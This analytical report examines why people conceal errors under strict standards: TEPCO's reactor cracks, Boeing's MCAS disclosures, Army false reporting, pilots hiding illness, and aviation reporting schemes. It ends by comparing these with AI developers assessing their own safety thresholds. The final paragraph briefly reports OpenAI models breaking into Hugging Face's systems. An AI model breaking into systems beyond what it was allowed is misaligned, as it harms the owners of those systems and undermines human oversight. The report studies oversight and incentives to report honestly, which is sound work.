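Cost is also the most obvious rival explanation for the Japanese reactor cases. The Deccan Herald reports that TEPCO hid flaws to save on repairs. But Modern Power Systems reports that some other utilities repaired cracked pipes and then did not report the cracks. They had already paid for the repairs, so they must have feared something else about reporting, perhaps a longer shutdown or public alarm. Several companies hid similar cracks under the same rules, which points to a shared cause more than to one company's dishonesty, although they also shared a regulator and some contractors. The strongest evidence against the old standard is the regulator's judgement on Onagawa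 1, because an operator has little reason to hide a crack if the rules let the reactor run safely with it for five years.

TEPCO also falsified results where no crack standard applied. According to NS Energy, staff manipulated air-tightness checks at Fukushima I-1 in 1991 and 1992 to lower the measured leakage, and the company later dismissed one employee and punished eight others. Such tests normally allow some leakage, so a zero-defect rule cannot explain this case, and some staff were evidently willing to cheat even to meet a nonzero limit.

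Boeing's case is more about high stakes than a demand for perfection, since Level B training allowed many differences between the two models. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) summarises the committee's broader explanation, which includes competition from Airbus, production pressure, a culture of concealment and Boeing's influence over the FAA. The best evidence of the threshold's influence is the 2013 email, which links how Boeing described MCAS to the training it might trigger. The threshold probably made Boeing less open about MCAS, but it does not explain Boeing's silence about another fault, which had no obvious link to simulator training. A warning that should have told pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work on about 80 percent of the fleet. Employees knew this, but Boeing kept delivering the aircraft without telling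 airlines or the FAA.

Weak oversight made concealment easier in both industries, and the penalties could be small. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of later safety violations, according to Newsmax. That is about 1 percent of the $280 million at stake in the Southwest contract. A severe threshold can also make a regulator less willing to investigate. If officials in Tokyo had vigorously pursued the tip-off in 2000, they might have had to close reactors they considered safe and explain the resulting power shortage to the public. They may have preferred a slow exchange of letters with TEPCO to avoid such closures, which was also why TEPCO had not reported the cracks.

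## Surveys and interviews with officers and pilots

Army officers and pilots risk their careers by admitting too much at work, but they have told researchers a good deal about what they leave out of their reports.

### More training than days to do it in

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) prompted the War on the Rocks commentary on mandatory training. Wong and Gerras, both retired Army officers teaching at the US Army War College, held discussions with "scores of officers" and some civilians. The officers included captains at two bases, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers at the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders.

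Wong and Gerras began with the number of requirements the Army imposed. A 2002 War College study had counted 297 days of mandatory training for company commanders, who had 256 days available, enough for at most 86 percent of it. Ten years later, the Army's inspector general examined 16 locations and found none where companies could finish all the training and administrative tasks in the Army's deployment cycle. Yet units could rarely report that they had left something out. Unlike the missile officers at Malmstrom, who could sometimes get a perfect score honestly, these commanders could not honestly report that they had completed everything.

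Officers usually began by denying that they had ever made a false report, but about 20 minutes into a discussion they would start to hint otherwise. When Wong and Gerras pressed for details, the officers spoke of "fudging", "massaging" and "checking the box". One captain described nine-man squads in which the smartest soldier took an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Another captain had walked in on his platoon sergeant printing certificates with soldiers' names on them. Officers routinely invented dates for the counselling sessions they were supposed to hold every quarter, checking only that the dates didn't fall on weekends. A third captain reported for months that 90 percent of his vehicles were ready, although he knew they would break down if he were ordered to move them.

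The people who received these reports often knew they were inaccurate. Staff officers at the Pentagon said they did not trust the compliance data, and one said he used to send in inaccurate data himself. A colonel explained that his brigade's report was due on Friday, so the battalions reported on Thursday and the companies on Wednesday, which meant that the companies had to describe events that had not happened yet. If everyone expects false reports, an officer risks very little by lying. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, scores carry no information when faking them takes no effort and brings no penalty. Similarly, a headquarters can learn little from these reports about which vehicles work.

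### Excuses, and reports from combat

Wong and Gerras use the term "ethical fading" for the process by which people stop seeing a choice as a moral one. They think officers became numb to false statements because they had to certify so many things. Distance also made lying easier. An officer who would be very uncomfortable lying to his superior's face about his unit's training might tick a box on a checklist that made the same false claim. Officers also told themselves that a requirement was stupid, or that a lie served the mission or their soldiers. In the mechanic's decision, such excuses reduce H, the amount he would give up to avoid deceiving his employer.

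Some of the examples came from war zones. After a bomb injured a platoon leader and his replacement, one captain falsified how far one of the people involved was from the blast, bypassing a check meant to protect people with possible brain injuries. He wanted to prevent a medical evacuation because he feared that his soldiers would die without a leader. Another officer said that readiness ratings for partner forces fell when an American unit arrived and rose when it was about to leave.

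Fear of punishment does not explain all of these cases. Units in Iraq and Afghanistan had to prepare a "storyboard", a PowerPoint account with pictures, after every contact with the enemy. One senior officer said people left contacts unreported to avoid the hassle. For them, L was only the time and effort of making the storyboard. A shorter form might have helped, but a promise not to punish honest reports would not have. Much of what Wong and Gerras found therefore concerns overload more than zero-defect standards.

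Some officers thought it acceptable to leave a simple negligent discharge, in which a soldier fires a weapon by mistake, unreported, while others thought leaders had a duty to report every one. A headquarters that sees a low count therefore can't tell whether there were few discharges or some went unreported. Competition also discouraged honest reporting. One officer said that a commander who truthfully reported 85 percent completion for a training course would look like the only one in the Army who had failed to complete it.

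Wong and Gerras recommended that the Army admit the problem and have a central authority review all requirements. For minor matters, they preferred sampling or auditing to an officer's signature. They also wanted leaders to accept reports of 85 percent in some areas, which is close to the 86 percent that units had time to complete in 2002. If the Army audited units without first cutting the requirements, it would catch people for not completing work they had no time to do.

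RallyPoint's *Army's paradox*, a commentary, reports that some readers agreed with the study and others felt it unfairly impugned the officer corps' integrity. The critics have a point, because the evidence is limited. Wong and Gerras assert that officers lie in the routine performance of their duties, but they had no random sample and did not count how many officers admitted to lying or how often. Their discussions cannot show whether a typical officer falsifies one form a year or one a day. Wong and Gerras also pressed officers who had denied making false reports, which may have led some to describe rough estimates as deception. That can't explain the nine certificates or the altered blast report, though, and the officers who described these had little to gain by inventing them.

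### The same complaint in 1970

The US Army War College heard similar complaints 45 years earlier, in a 1970 study for which 415 officers completed a questionnaire and about 250 took part in group discussions. Judges sorted the written comments by theme. Distorted reports were the most common theme, with 189 mentions, ahead of selfish or ambitious behaviour with 166. One way of reclassifying a fault as something milder was to record soldiers who were absent without leave as being on leave, to satisfy a commander's desire for "Zero Defect" statistics.

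The officers' numerical ratings were less alarming than their comments. On a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (great), they rated the difference between the Army's ideals and its actual standards at 3.02 on average, and more than half chose "moderate". An open question about what is wrong will attract complaints. The officers also tended to rate people they had recently served with as closer to the ideals than the officer corps as a whole, although the two questions used different scales. They may have been lenient towards colleagues, or they may have overestimated how badly strangers behaved. The second possibility is a reason to be careful with opinion figures such as the 61 percent of officers who saw a zero-defects mentality in 1996.

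The 1970 study put more weight than the other study on ambition and short tours of command as causes. One captain wrote that commanders avoided honest reports on their equipment because they held their posts so briefly that even one poor report would reflect badly on them. If a commander files four reports before moving on, one bad report spoils a quarter of his record, but it would spoil only a twelfth if he stayed long enough to file twelve. The study recommended longer and more stable commands, which would make each report matter less without changing any pass mark.

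Kissel blamed the military cuts of the 1990s for intolerance of mistakes, and Wong and Gerras thought that the cuts of their own time had intensified competition. But the officers of 1970 described much the same pressure in an Army that had expanded rapidly for the Vietnam War, so cuts cannot be the only cause. The two War College studies are not fully independent, because Wong and Gerras quoted the earlier one.

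### Why pilots may hide an illness

Pilots must meet medical standards to keep flying. Hoffman (2023), in *Aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance due to fear for aeromedical certificate loss*, explains that a pilot who discloses a new symptom at a routine examination may lose the ability to fly, temporarily or permanently. An examiner can measure blood pressure and eyesight, but often has to rely on the pilot to report headaches, low mood or a prescription from another doctor. A pilot who doesn't mention these will probably pass.

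Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Lie to Fly' Is Part of Pilot Culture* reports that the health standard for military pilots allows some flexibility for individual circumstances. Each pilot is still either cleared to fly or grounded, so a pilot who is unsure how an examiner will treat a symptom may expect to be grounded. Many Air Force flight surgeons wear flight suits and fly a certain number of hours a year, partly so that pilots will trust them enough to tell them the truth.

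Pilots can also avoid the problem by not seeing a doctor, because an undiagnosed headache is easier to leave off a form than a named neurological condition. Polinsky and Shavell found the same effect for companies, where a duty to disclose bad results discourages testing. The effect is worse for pilots, because a pilot who skips a test may also miss the chance of early treatment.

### How many pilots admit to it

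In 2022, the neurologist William Hoffman and six other physicians published a survey of 3,765 American pilots. They recruited pilots through social media advertisements and Air Force medical clinics, according to Practical Neurology's *Airline pilots may hide medical problems according to new research study*. The statements pilots could agree or disagree with included that they had "misrepresented or withheld information on a written healthcare questionnaire for fear of certificate loss" and that they had flown despite a new symptom that warranted evaluation (General Aviation News, 2023).

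The main results come from Practical Neurology, Fox News' *Pilots find it difficult to reach out for health treatment* and an article by the pilots' union, ALPA's *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023):

| What pilots reported | Share |
|---|---|
| A history of avoiding health care | 56.1% |
| Seeking informal medical care | 45.7% |
| Misrepresenting or withholding health information | 26.8% |
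| Not disclosing a prescription medicine | 7% |

The 26.8 percent figure is better evidence of concealment than the 56.1 percent figure, which includes much milder behaviour, such as asking a friend who is a doctor for advice. But a "written healthcare questionnaire" could be a form at a family doctor's office as well as an application for a certificate, and the survey statement sets no time limit, so the 26.8 percent does not mean that a quarter of current certificates rest on false answers. ALPA also cautions that the results do not specifically reflect the behaviour of airline pilots.

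Military pilots reported more nondisclosure than civilian pilots, union members more than non-members, and pilots aged 25 to 40 more than those over 60. This fits the idea that people hide more when they have more to lose, since a young professional could lose decades of pay, unlike a retired hobbyist. But women also reported more nondisclosure than men, which having more to lose does not obviously explain.

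Some people avoid doctors whatever their job, so a comparison with non-pilots is useful. In *Healthcare related aversion and care seeking patterns of female aviators* (2021), 83.7 percent of 154 female pilots had experienced aversion to health care, compared with 27.5 percent of 131 women who were not pilots. The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the two groups may differ in more than their need for a medical certificate.

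In the survey reported in *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, 346 of 1,220 pilots (28.3 percent) said they did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms because they feared losing their certificate. When asked to assume a procedure that guaranteed no effect on their careers, 659 (54 percent) said they were willing to report symptoms. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of the guarantee, because many pilots may have had no symptoms to report. A regulator also can't easily guarantee that an illness will never affect a career, since some pilots are too ill to fly.

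American policy has moved toward protection. In April 2024, an advisory committee to the FAA recommended a non-punitive way for pilots to disclose mental health conditions and treatment. This lowers L, but it will work only if pilots believe that they can usually keep flying, or return to it soon, if they answer honestly.

Accident investigators don't have to rely on pilots' candour, because they can examine medical records and test for drugs after a crash. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* estimates that unreported health issues played a part in 5 percent of fatal accidents in American general aviation (mostly private and other non-airline flying) in 2015, and describes this as probably an underestimate. The figure can't be compared with the 26.8 percent, because most hidden conditions never cause a crash, but it confirms that some pilots conceal conditions that matter for safety.

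### Who answers, and what they leave out

Hoffman's team did not draw its respondents at random, and nobody knows how many pilots saw the advertisements and ignored them. A Norwegian survey shows how much nonresponse could matter. For *Under-Reporting of Self-Reported Medical Conditions in Aviation*, Strand, Lystrup and Martinussen (2022) invited 9,027 applicants for aviation medical certificates, and 1,616 (18 percent) responded. Suppose a quarter of those respondents had admitted to hiding a condition. The true share among everyone invited would be about 4 percent if all the nonrespondents were honest, and 87 percent if all of them were hiding something. Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey answers alone cannot rule them out.

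Relying on volunteers may skew a survey's results in either direction. Pilots angry about the medical rules have a reason to click on an advertisement for a survey about them. But a reader of General Aviation News asked why pilots who hide medical conditions would take part, since a savvy person would not trust a promise of anonymity. The missile officers who answered Holmes's survey had similar reasons both to complain and to keep quiet.

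Some people also give a false answer without meaning to. An officer who thinks of an invented counselling date as paperwork may sincerely say he has never lied in a report. Wong and Gerras cite an Army survey of more than 20,000 people in which 93 percent said that the Army's values, including honor and integrity, lined up well with their own. Many of them could still have signed false certificates. Questions about specific acts, such as leaving a medicine off a form, are harder to answer falsely by accident, but they still miss pilots who don't realise they are ill. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a review of earlier research, found that pilots tend to be overconfident about their own mental health.

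Self-reports are much better at showing that a practice exists and what reasons people give for it than at measuring how common it is. In Hoffman's survey, 994 pilots said they had misrepresented or withheld health information. Unless many of them admitted to something they hadn't done, such concealment is a serious problem even if every pilot who ignored the survey had been honest about their health.

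### When the better unit reports more errors

Comparisons between groups are also risky because some groups may hide fewer of their errors than others. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared medication errors in eight hospital units with how staff rated their unit's leadership and teamwork. The well-led units had higher rates of detected errors, the opposite of what Edmondson had expected. An observer who did not know the error rates then studied the units and found that staff talked about mistakes more openly in those with high rates. The most likely explanation is that the well-led units hid fewer of their errors.

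Eight units are too few to prove a general rule, and the study does not show that units with more recorded errors were actually safer. But it illustrates how a count of reported errors can reflect willingness to report as well as the number of errors made. A hospital that had ranked Edmondson's units by their error counts and replaced the managers of those with the most might well have dismissed the managers whose staff were most willing to report a mistake. The pilot survey may be ambiguous in a similar way, since younger pilots may have hidden no more than older ones and been more open about it. Wong and Gerras likewise found that junior officers were more willing than senior ones to describe their own struggles with honesty, which does not mean that the senior officers had lied less.

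## What happened to error reports when the penalties changed

Comparing the same workplace before and after a change in penalties avoids some of the problems of comparing different groups, because most of the people and equipment stay the same. If reports rise sharply within weeks of a promise of immunity, the error rate probably hasn't risen sharply too. Aviation authorities have changed how they treat reported errors several times since the 1960s, but they usually changed something else at the same time.

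### Immunity for near misses, 1968 to 1971

The FAA had encouraged pilots to report near collisions voluntarily since 1959, according to its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968). It came to believe that many kept quiet because a report might reveal that they had broken a rule. From 1 January 1968 it promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near collision, even if an investigation uncovered a violation. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the promise to the end of 1971. Pilots could ask the FAA to keep a report from the public, but the FAA itself knew who had sent it.

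It is unclear how the number of reports changed. Eisenbraun (1980), in a law journal comment titled *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that the FAA withdrew immunity after about a year and that reports then fell dramatically, until there were too few to be useful. He gives no counts and relies on testimony from a 1979 hearing at which supporters of immunity were defending a later scheme. His date also conflicts with the FAA circular, under which immunity lasted four years. The FAA's chronology, quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), gives a different reason for ending immunity, which is that later reports had only confirmed what the agency learned from those of 1968. The FAA had given a similar reason for closing an earlier voluntary scheme.

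The reports of 1968 were also a poor guide to where aircraft collided. Most of the hazardous near misses reported were in congested airspace around large airports with air traffic control, while most of that year's 38 collisions were in uncongested airspace, at or near airports without it. One likely reason is that even with immunity, people can report only the errors they know about, and pilots can't report an aircraft they never saw.

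### A scheme that few people used, and its replacement

In May 1975, a few months after an airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia and killed 92 people, the FAA offered immunity for reports of almost any safety problem. It excluded accidents, crimes, reckless operations, gross negligence and wilful misconduct. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the scheme received no reports in six months. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the recipient of the reports.

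In April 1976, NASA took over that job, and the scheme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA is a research agency with no power to punish pilots. ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Eisenbraun describes a roughly tenfold jump, which implies that the FAA's version had eventually received a few reports.

The FAA had offered immunity under both schemes, so a milder penalty cannot explain the jump in reports. L in the mechanic's decision was already close to zero on paper in 1975, but pilots did not trust the FAA to keep its promise. Bringing in NASA also persuaded the main pilots' and controllers' organisations to recommend the scheme to their members, and their support may have mattered as much as sending the reports to NASA instead of the FAA.

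Eisenbraun describes how NASA handled a report in the early years:

1. The reporter filled in a form with a detachable strip carrying his name and sent it to NASA.
2. A lawyer or pilot at NASA checked whether it described a crime or an accident. If so, NASA forwarded it, with the name, to the Justice Department or the National Transportation Safety Board.
3. An analyst looked for urgent hazards and could telephone the reporter for details. About 16 percent of reports needed a call.
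4. NASA returned the strip to the reporter as proof of filing and deleted anything else that could identify him, aiming to do so within 72 hours.
5. Staff entered the anonymous text in a database and destroyed the original within 45 days.

NASA then warned whoever could fix the problem. One pilot flying near Las Vegas on a moonless night reported that controllers had cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report, and the FAA changed its procedures.

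The protection has two parts. The FAA may not use the report itself as evidence, except for crimes and accidents, and CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* lists the same terms today. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the reporter can still escape the penalty by showing that he filed in time. A pilot therefore has a lot to gain from filing if he suspects that a controller noticed his mistake, but he gains nothing for himself if he is sure that nobody did. A self-interested pilot would mainly report errors that might have come out anyway, so the scheme still relies partly on people's concern for safety.

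### The 1979 dispute over immunity

In March 1979, Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, proposed keeping reports anonymous but ending the waiver of punishment. He told Congress that immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, a period in which the FAA completed 324 such actions. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond called this abuse, although it was a success for anyone trying to collect reports.

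His opponents disputed the damage. Congressman John Burton found that about 28 percent of the halted cases failed because the FAA did not ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed. ASRS managers examined about 3,300 such enquiries from 1978 and found that only 175 matched a report.

Under the compromise, a report protected only the person who filed it, whereas it had previously protected everyone involved. Reporters now had to prove that they had filed within 10 days, and they lost the protection if the FAA had found them in violation since the scheme began. The FAA would also complete its investigation and could record a violation, but it would not impose a fine or suspension.

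After this change, intake rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 reports a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*. This suggests that broad immunity was not the main reason people reported. The narrower rule may have contributed to the rise, because two pilots in the same cockpit now each needed their own report. Air traffic also grew and more people heard of the scheme, so the increase is not all due to pilots becoming more honest.

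Reports from controllers also fell, which the total does not show. Controllers sent 44.5 percent of roughly the first 14,000 reports, or more than 2,000 a year. In March 1996, they sent 83 of the 2,568 reports NASA received, a rate of about 1,000 a year (NASA, 1996). That month may have been unusual, and the controller workforce had changed almost completely after the FAA fired three quarters of it in 1981. But the controllers' union had warned in 1979 that its members would hesitate to report if they might implicate colleagues or pilots, and the compromise removed the protection for those people.

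ASRS is still operating, but Aviation Consumer's *Aviation Safety and Reporting System ASRS in Jeopardy* describes it as under review after nearly 50 years and urges pilots to write in support of it.

### Counts that changed without a change in penalty

The FAA kept its own count of near collisions alongside NASA's reports. After the mass firing of 1981, the FAA often cited a falling count as evidence that flying was as safe as before. In *Aviation Safety*, a report for Congress, Moore (1987) writes that a consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many near collisions missing from the database. Officials entered a report only after investigating it, and they had never investigated some of the reports.

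The FAA then revised its figure for 1983 from 286 to 475, and its figure for 1984 from 299 to 589. The revision almost doubled the 1984 figure without any change in pilots' behaviour. The original figures were therefore a poor basis for judging the effect of a change in penalties, because they depended on how the FAA kept its records.

The FAA also defined near misses loosely, counting any encounter that a pilot believed to be one, whatever the distance. Pilot reports later fell from 758 in 1985 to 102 in 2011, according to *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*. Cockpit equipment that warns of nearby aircraft probably accounts for much of this fall, though some pilots may have reported only to NASA.

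### Denmark, 1997 to 2001

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law weakened the protection for people who reported incidents by forcing the aviation authority to reveal what they had written. Airlines and other operators complained, and the accident investigation board stopped sharing extra information with the authority. Reports in 1998 fell to half their 1996 level, according to the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007).

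The penalties had not changed, so people probably feared publicity, or what others might do with the published details. Two years of figures are weak evidence, since a small country's count can vary a lot by chance. But investigators refused to share information in response to the same disclosure, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

A Danish law that took effect in August 2001 made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment. It also made breaching that confidentiality an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. Denmark told ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, that reporting had clearly improved over two years. Peter Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at Naviair, the Danish air traffic control company, reported that the number of reports from controllers rose from about 15 in the year before the new system to more than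 900 in its first year.

That increase is probably the most dramatic in the field, but it exaggerates how much controllers had been hiding. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose only from about 15 to between 40 and 50, and the rest of the increase came from other kinds of event. A threefold rise is still large, and it is hard to believe that controllers suddenly made three times as many serious errors. The law made reporting less risky and mandatory at the same time, so we can't tell from the figures which change mattered more.

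*From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007) claims that reports increased hugely in every system that shifted to confidentiality. People whose schemes attracted few reports have less reason to write about them, so the published cases may be the successful ones. FlightGlobal argues that controllers who fear prosecution will not dare to file reports. Denmark's experience in 1997 fits that argument, although it involved disclosure rather than prosecution.

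### Misclassified errors at Dallas-Fort Worth

An American air traffic controller commits an "operational error" by letting aircraft come too close together. Near airports, the usual minimum is 3 miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. The error can lead to retraining or removal from duty.

In 2005, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that managers at the radar facility serving Dallas-Fort Worth had for years taken controllers' word on whether they had made an error, without replaying the radar and voice recordings. The FAA put three managers on performance improvement plans and promised unannounced inspections. The managers then began to investigate suspected errors but misclassified many of them, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *OIG Investigation* (2008).

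Between November 2005 and July 2007, managers at Dallas-Fort Worth recorded 62 controller errors and deviations either as the pilot's fault or as no event at all. Fifteen of these were in the two most serious categories. Over four months in 2007, a quarter of the facility's "pilot deviations" (8 of 32) should have counted as controller errors, compared with about 3 percent (14 of 533) at similar facilities. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Readings from different radar sensors could differ by up to 300 feet for the same event, and managers often used data from a sensor that showed enough separation instead of the one the controller had been watching. At least three pilots received letters of warning or correction for events that investigators attributed to controllers.

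The motive is less clear. Two managers told investigators that their job was to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller. The inspector general found no evidence that performance pay had contributed. Pay rises depended on the whole FAA meeting at least 27 of 30 national targets, and only one target concerned errors, so a single facility could hardly affect pay. But quality assurance staff reported to the managers whose error count they were checking. In August 2007 the FAA also named Dallas-Fort Worth its regional facility of the year, partly because of its error count.

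The FAA's national targets allowed about two serious errors per million operations, so these managers did not formally face a zero-defect standard. The case shows that people may hide errors to protect colleagues or a facility's reputation even when the formal limit is above zero.

### The rise in controller errors after 2009

In 2008 the FAA introduced the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which let controllers report their own errors without punishment. Recorded errors stayed between 1,234 and 1,391 a year from fiscal 2006 to 2009, then rose 53 percent in fiscal 2010, from 1,234 to 1,887. The FAA attributed much of the increase to better reporting.

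The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) disagreed in part. Computers at the high-altitude control centres had been detecting errors automatically for years, so controllers there had little chance to hide them. Errors at those centres rose too. In Southern California, the FAA had also withdrawn permission for aircraft landing side by side to fly closer together than normal, and it counted 147 such landings as errors. Separating these out gives the following comparison:

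| | Fiscal 2009 | Fiscal 2010 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude centres with automatic detection | 353 | 489 | 39% |
| All other facilities, without the 147 landings | 881 | 1,251 | 42% |
| Reclassified California landings | 0 | 147 | |
| Total | 1,234 | 1,887 | 53% |

Error counts rose at almost the same rate at facilities that relied on controllers to report errors as they did elsewhere. If better reporting had caused most of the increase, the counts should have risen much faster at the facilities that relied on controllers. Those facilities were also gaining automatic detection and better replay tools, which would have raised their counts even without ATSAP. The comparison gives little reason to credit ATSAP with the rise in the official count, though it assumes that the true error rate changed by a similar amount everywhere, which may be wrong.

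Better evidence for the programme is that about half of the event reports to ATSAP described something missing from the FAA's quality assurance database, so the facility's managers did not know about it. If ATSAP reports were a random sample of all events, the official database would be missing about half of them. The true share could be higher, because controllers have most reason to seek protection when they think someone has already noticed the error. It could also be lower, because some ATSAP reports concern potential problems that need not appear in the database. The controllers' union, NATCA, claims in *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety* that no other programme had identified and fixed more problems since 2008.

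Later figures are also hard to interpret. The count for fiscal 2011 was nearly unchanged at 1,895, but the FAA had removed 157 events at Charlotte after deciding they did not meet the definition of a runway incursion. The Washington Times (2013) reports an estimate of 2,500 errors for fiscal 2012.

### Whether immunity makes people careless

In the simple model, a mechanic who expects a lenient penalty takes less care with the bolt. The exclusions in protected schemes limit this effect, as does the 1979 rule that denied ASRS protection to people who already had a violation. Pilots also have a strong reason to be careful because they are usually aboard the aircraft.

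Direct evidence is scarce. Bond's 116 blocked cases show that some people escaped punishment, but not that they or anyone else flew less carefully as a result. His opponents replied that none of the abuses had involved an accident, injury or death, but the scheme did not cover accidents, which weakens their reply.

The American controller figures give some support to critics of immunity. Automatically detected errors rose by 39 percent shortly after ATSAP began, and errors in the most serious category rose from 37 in fiscal 2009 to 55 two years later. The rise in serious errors could be chance, but the 39 percent rise is too large for that. Changes in traffic, staffing or procedures might explain it just as well as carelessness. The FAA could test this by checking whether automatically detected errors rose sooner at facilities that joined the programme early.

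### Measuring pilots before they practise

Airlines can also learn about errors without asking anyone to admit them. Since 1990 the FAA has let airlines replace traditional pilot training and checks with an Advanced Qualification Program, which they design around the skills their pilots need. When pilots return for periodic training, an instructor has them fly a few selected manoeuvres in a simulator before any briefing or practice. This "first look" shows how well they have kept their skills since the previous session.

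A pilot who does poorly on the first look does not fail. He practises the manoeuvre until he meets the standard, but he must still pass a separate evaluation, usually a complete simulated flight, before returning to work. Suppose 100 pilots fly an engine failure on take-off, 88 meet the standard at the first attempt, and all 100 meet it after practice. An airline that saw only the final pass rate of 100 percent would not know that 12 pilots had lost the skill. With the first-look results, it can see this and schedule that manoeuvre more often.

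A first look is a non-jeopardy assessment used alongside an unchanged pass mark, much like the extra simulator sessions that missile crews gained after the Malmstrom scandal. Pilots have little motive to hide an error because the assessment carries no penalty, and little opportunity because an instructor is present. But they know they are being watched in a simulator, so a first look cannot measure what they do, or leave out of a report, on an ordinary flight.

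### Strict standards with a duty to report

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, shows that an organisation can be very strict and still want to hear about defects. The Navy created it after the submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. It covers only the parts and work that keep water out of the submarine and allow it to surface after flooding. A shipyard must prove with documents, such as test records, that this work meets the requirements, and outside auditors check it.

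A shipyard that cannot meet a requirement may ask the Navy's engineers to approve a departure from it. The engineers can accept the defect, limit how the submarine operates or demand a repair. An honest report leads to an engineering decision rather than automatic failure, much as it does under Japan's later rules for cracked reactors. The nuclear forces, by contrast, punished every small mistake under "micro-perfection".

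In 2003, Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It had lost one since then, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. These figures support SUBSAFE as a whole, but they cannot show how much its openness about defects contributed. Most of the earlier losses involved much older designs, and the Navy also improved its training and engineering after 1963.

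The Navy's reactor programme has a similar reputation. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 held it up as an example to NASA, noting that the programme had never had a reactor accident and that its leaders encouraged people to voice minority opinions and report bad news. But sailors in the programme cheated on the qualification exam at Charleston. Evidently, people who would openly report a faulty valve may still cheat on a test that decides their promotion.

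SUBSAFE's proof requirement did not prevent every falsification either. In 2021, Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to fraud after falsifying the results of strength and toughness tests on steel for Navy submarines over three decades. According to the Justice Department, she sometimes did so because she thought it was "stupid" to test the steel at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit. Despite the strict requirement, one person could change the results, and the auditors had relied on her records.

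### Why the counts seldom isolate the pass mark

Only the Southern California change redefined what counted as an error, and it added 147 errors to the count by including landings handled in a way that controllers had previously been allowed to use. The others changed the punishment, the confidentiality of reports or who received them. The Air Force's missile reform also left the pass mark unchanged. If reports rose after a change that did not alter the standard, the rise may show that people had been leaving errors unreported, but it does not show that a demand for perfection was the reason.

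Radar recordings offer a better way to study the pass mark, because they show how close aircraft came whether or not anyone reported it. Suppose the recordings show 100 cases in which aircraft passed between 2.8 and 3 miles apart, just inside the 3-mile limit, and 100 in which they passed between 2 and 2.2 miles apart. If the official record includes 40 of the first group and 90 of the second, someone is leaving out the narrow failures. Researchers could then check whether, when the limit changed but the penalties didn't, the underreporting shifted to cases just inside the new limit. That would test outside the laboratory whether people are most tempted to hide a result when they have only just missed the mark.

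## What AI developers stand to lose by declaring a risk threshold crossed

An AI developer that concludes its model is dangerous may have to delay a product or pay for expensive safeguards. The developer itself decides what the test results mean. Outsiders can rarely check its reporting, because it runs most of the tests for dangerous abilities and holds nearly all the results. In air traffic control, by contrast, investigators can replay a radar recording to check whether controllers reported an error.

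### From a test result to a safeguard

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

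The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* from March 2025 had roughly these steps:

1. Anthropic makes a preliminary assessment of whether a new model might be near a capability threshold.
2. If it might be, Anthropic tests the model more thoroughly.
3. Anthropic decides whether the model needs stronger safeguards.
4. If so, it checks its protections against misuse and against theft of the model.
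5. If they are good enough, it carries on. If not, it restricts the model's release and further training.

A model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The safeguards for such a model in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) include programs called classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them.

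OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

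Developers stand to lose more than their engineers' time. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests, which annoys customers, and a delayed model earns nothing while competitors improve theirs.

### How far this resembles a zero-defect test

Under a safety framework, concluding that a model has crossed one threshold is enough to trigger safeguards, much as one error is enough to fail a zero-defect test. A model that crosses the threshold for cyberattacks needs new safeguards even if it falls well short of the thresholds for weapons and AI research.

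The developer also judges for itself whether its models have crossed a risk threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it would review the incident with its own Safety and Security Committee and Safety Advisory Group. Boeing, by contrast, had to leave the decision on pilot training to the FAA.

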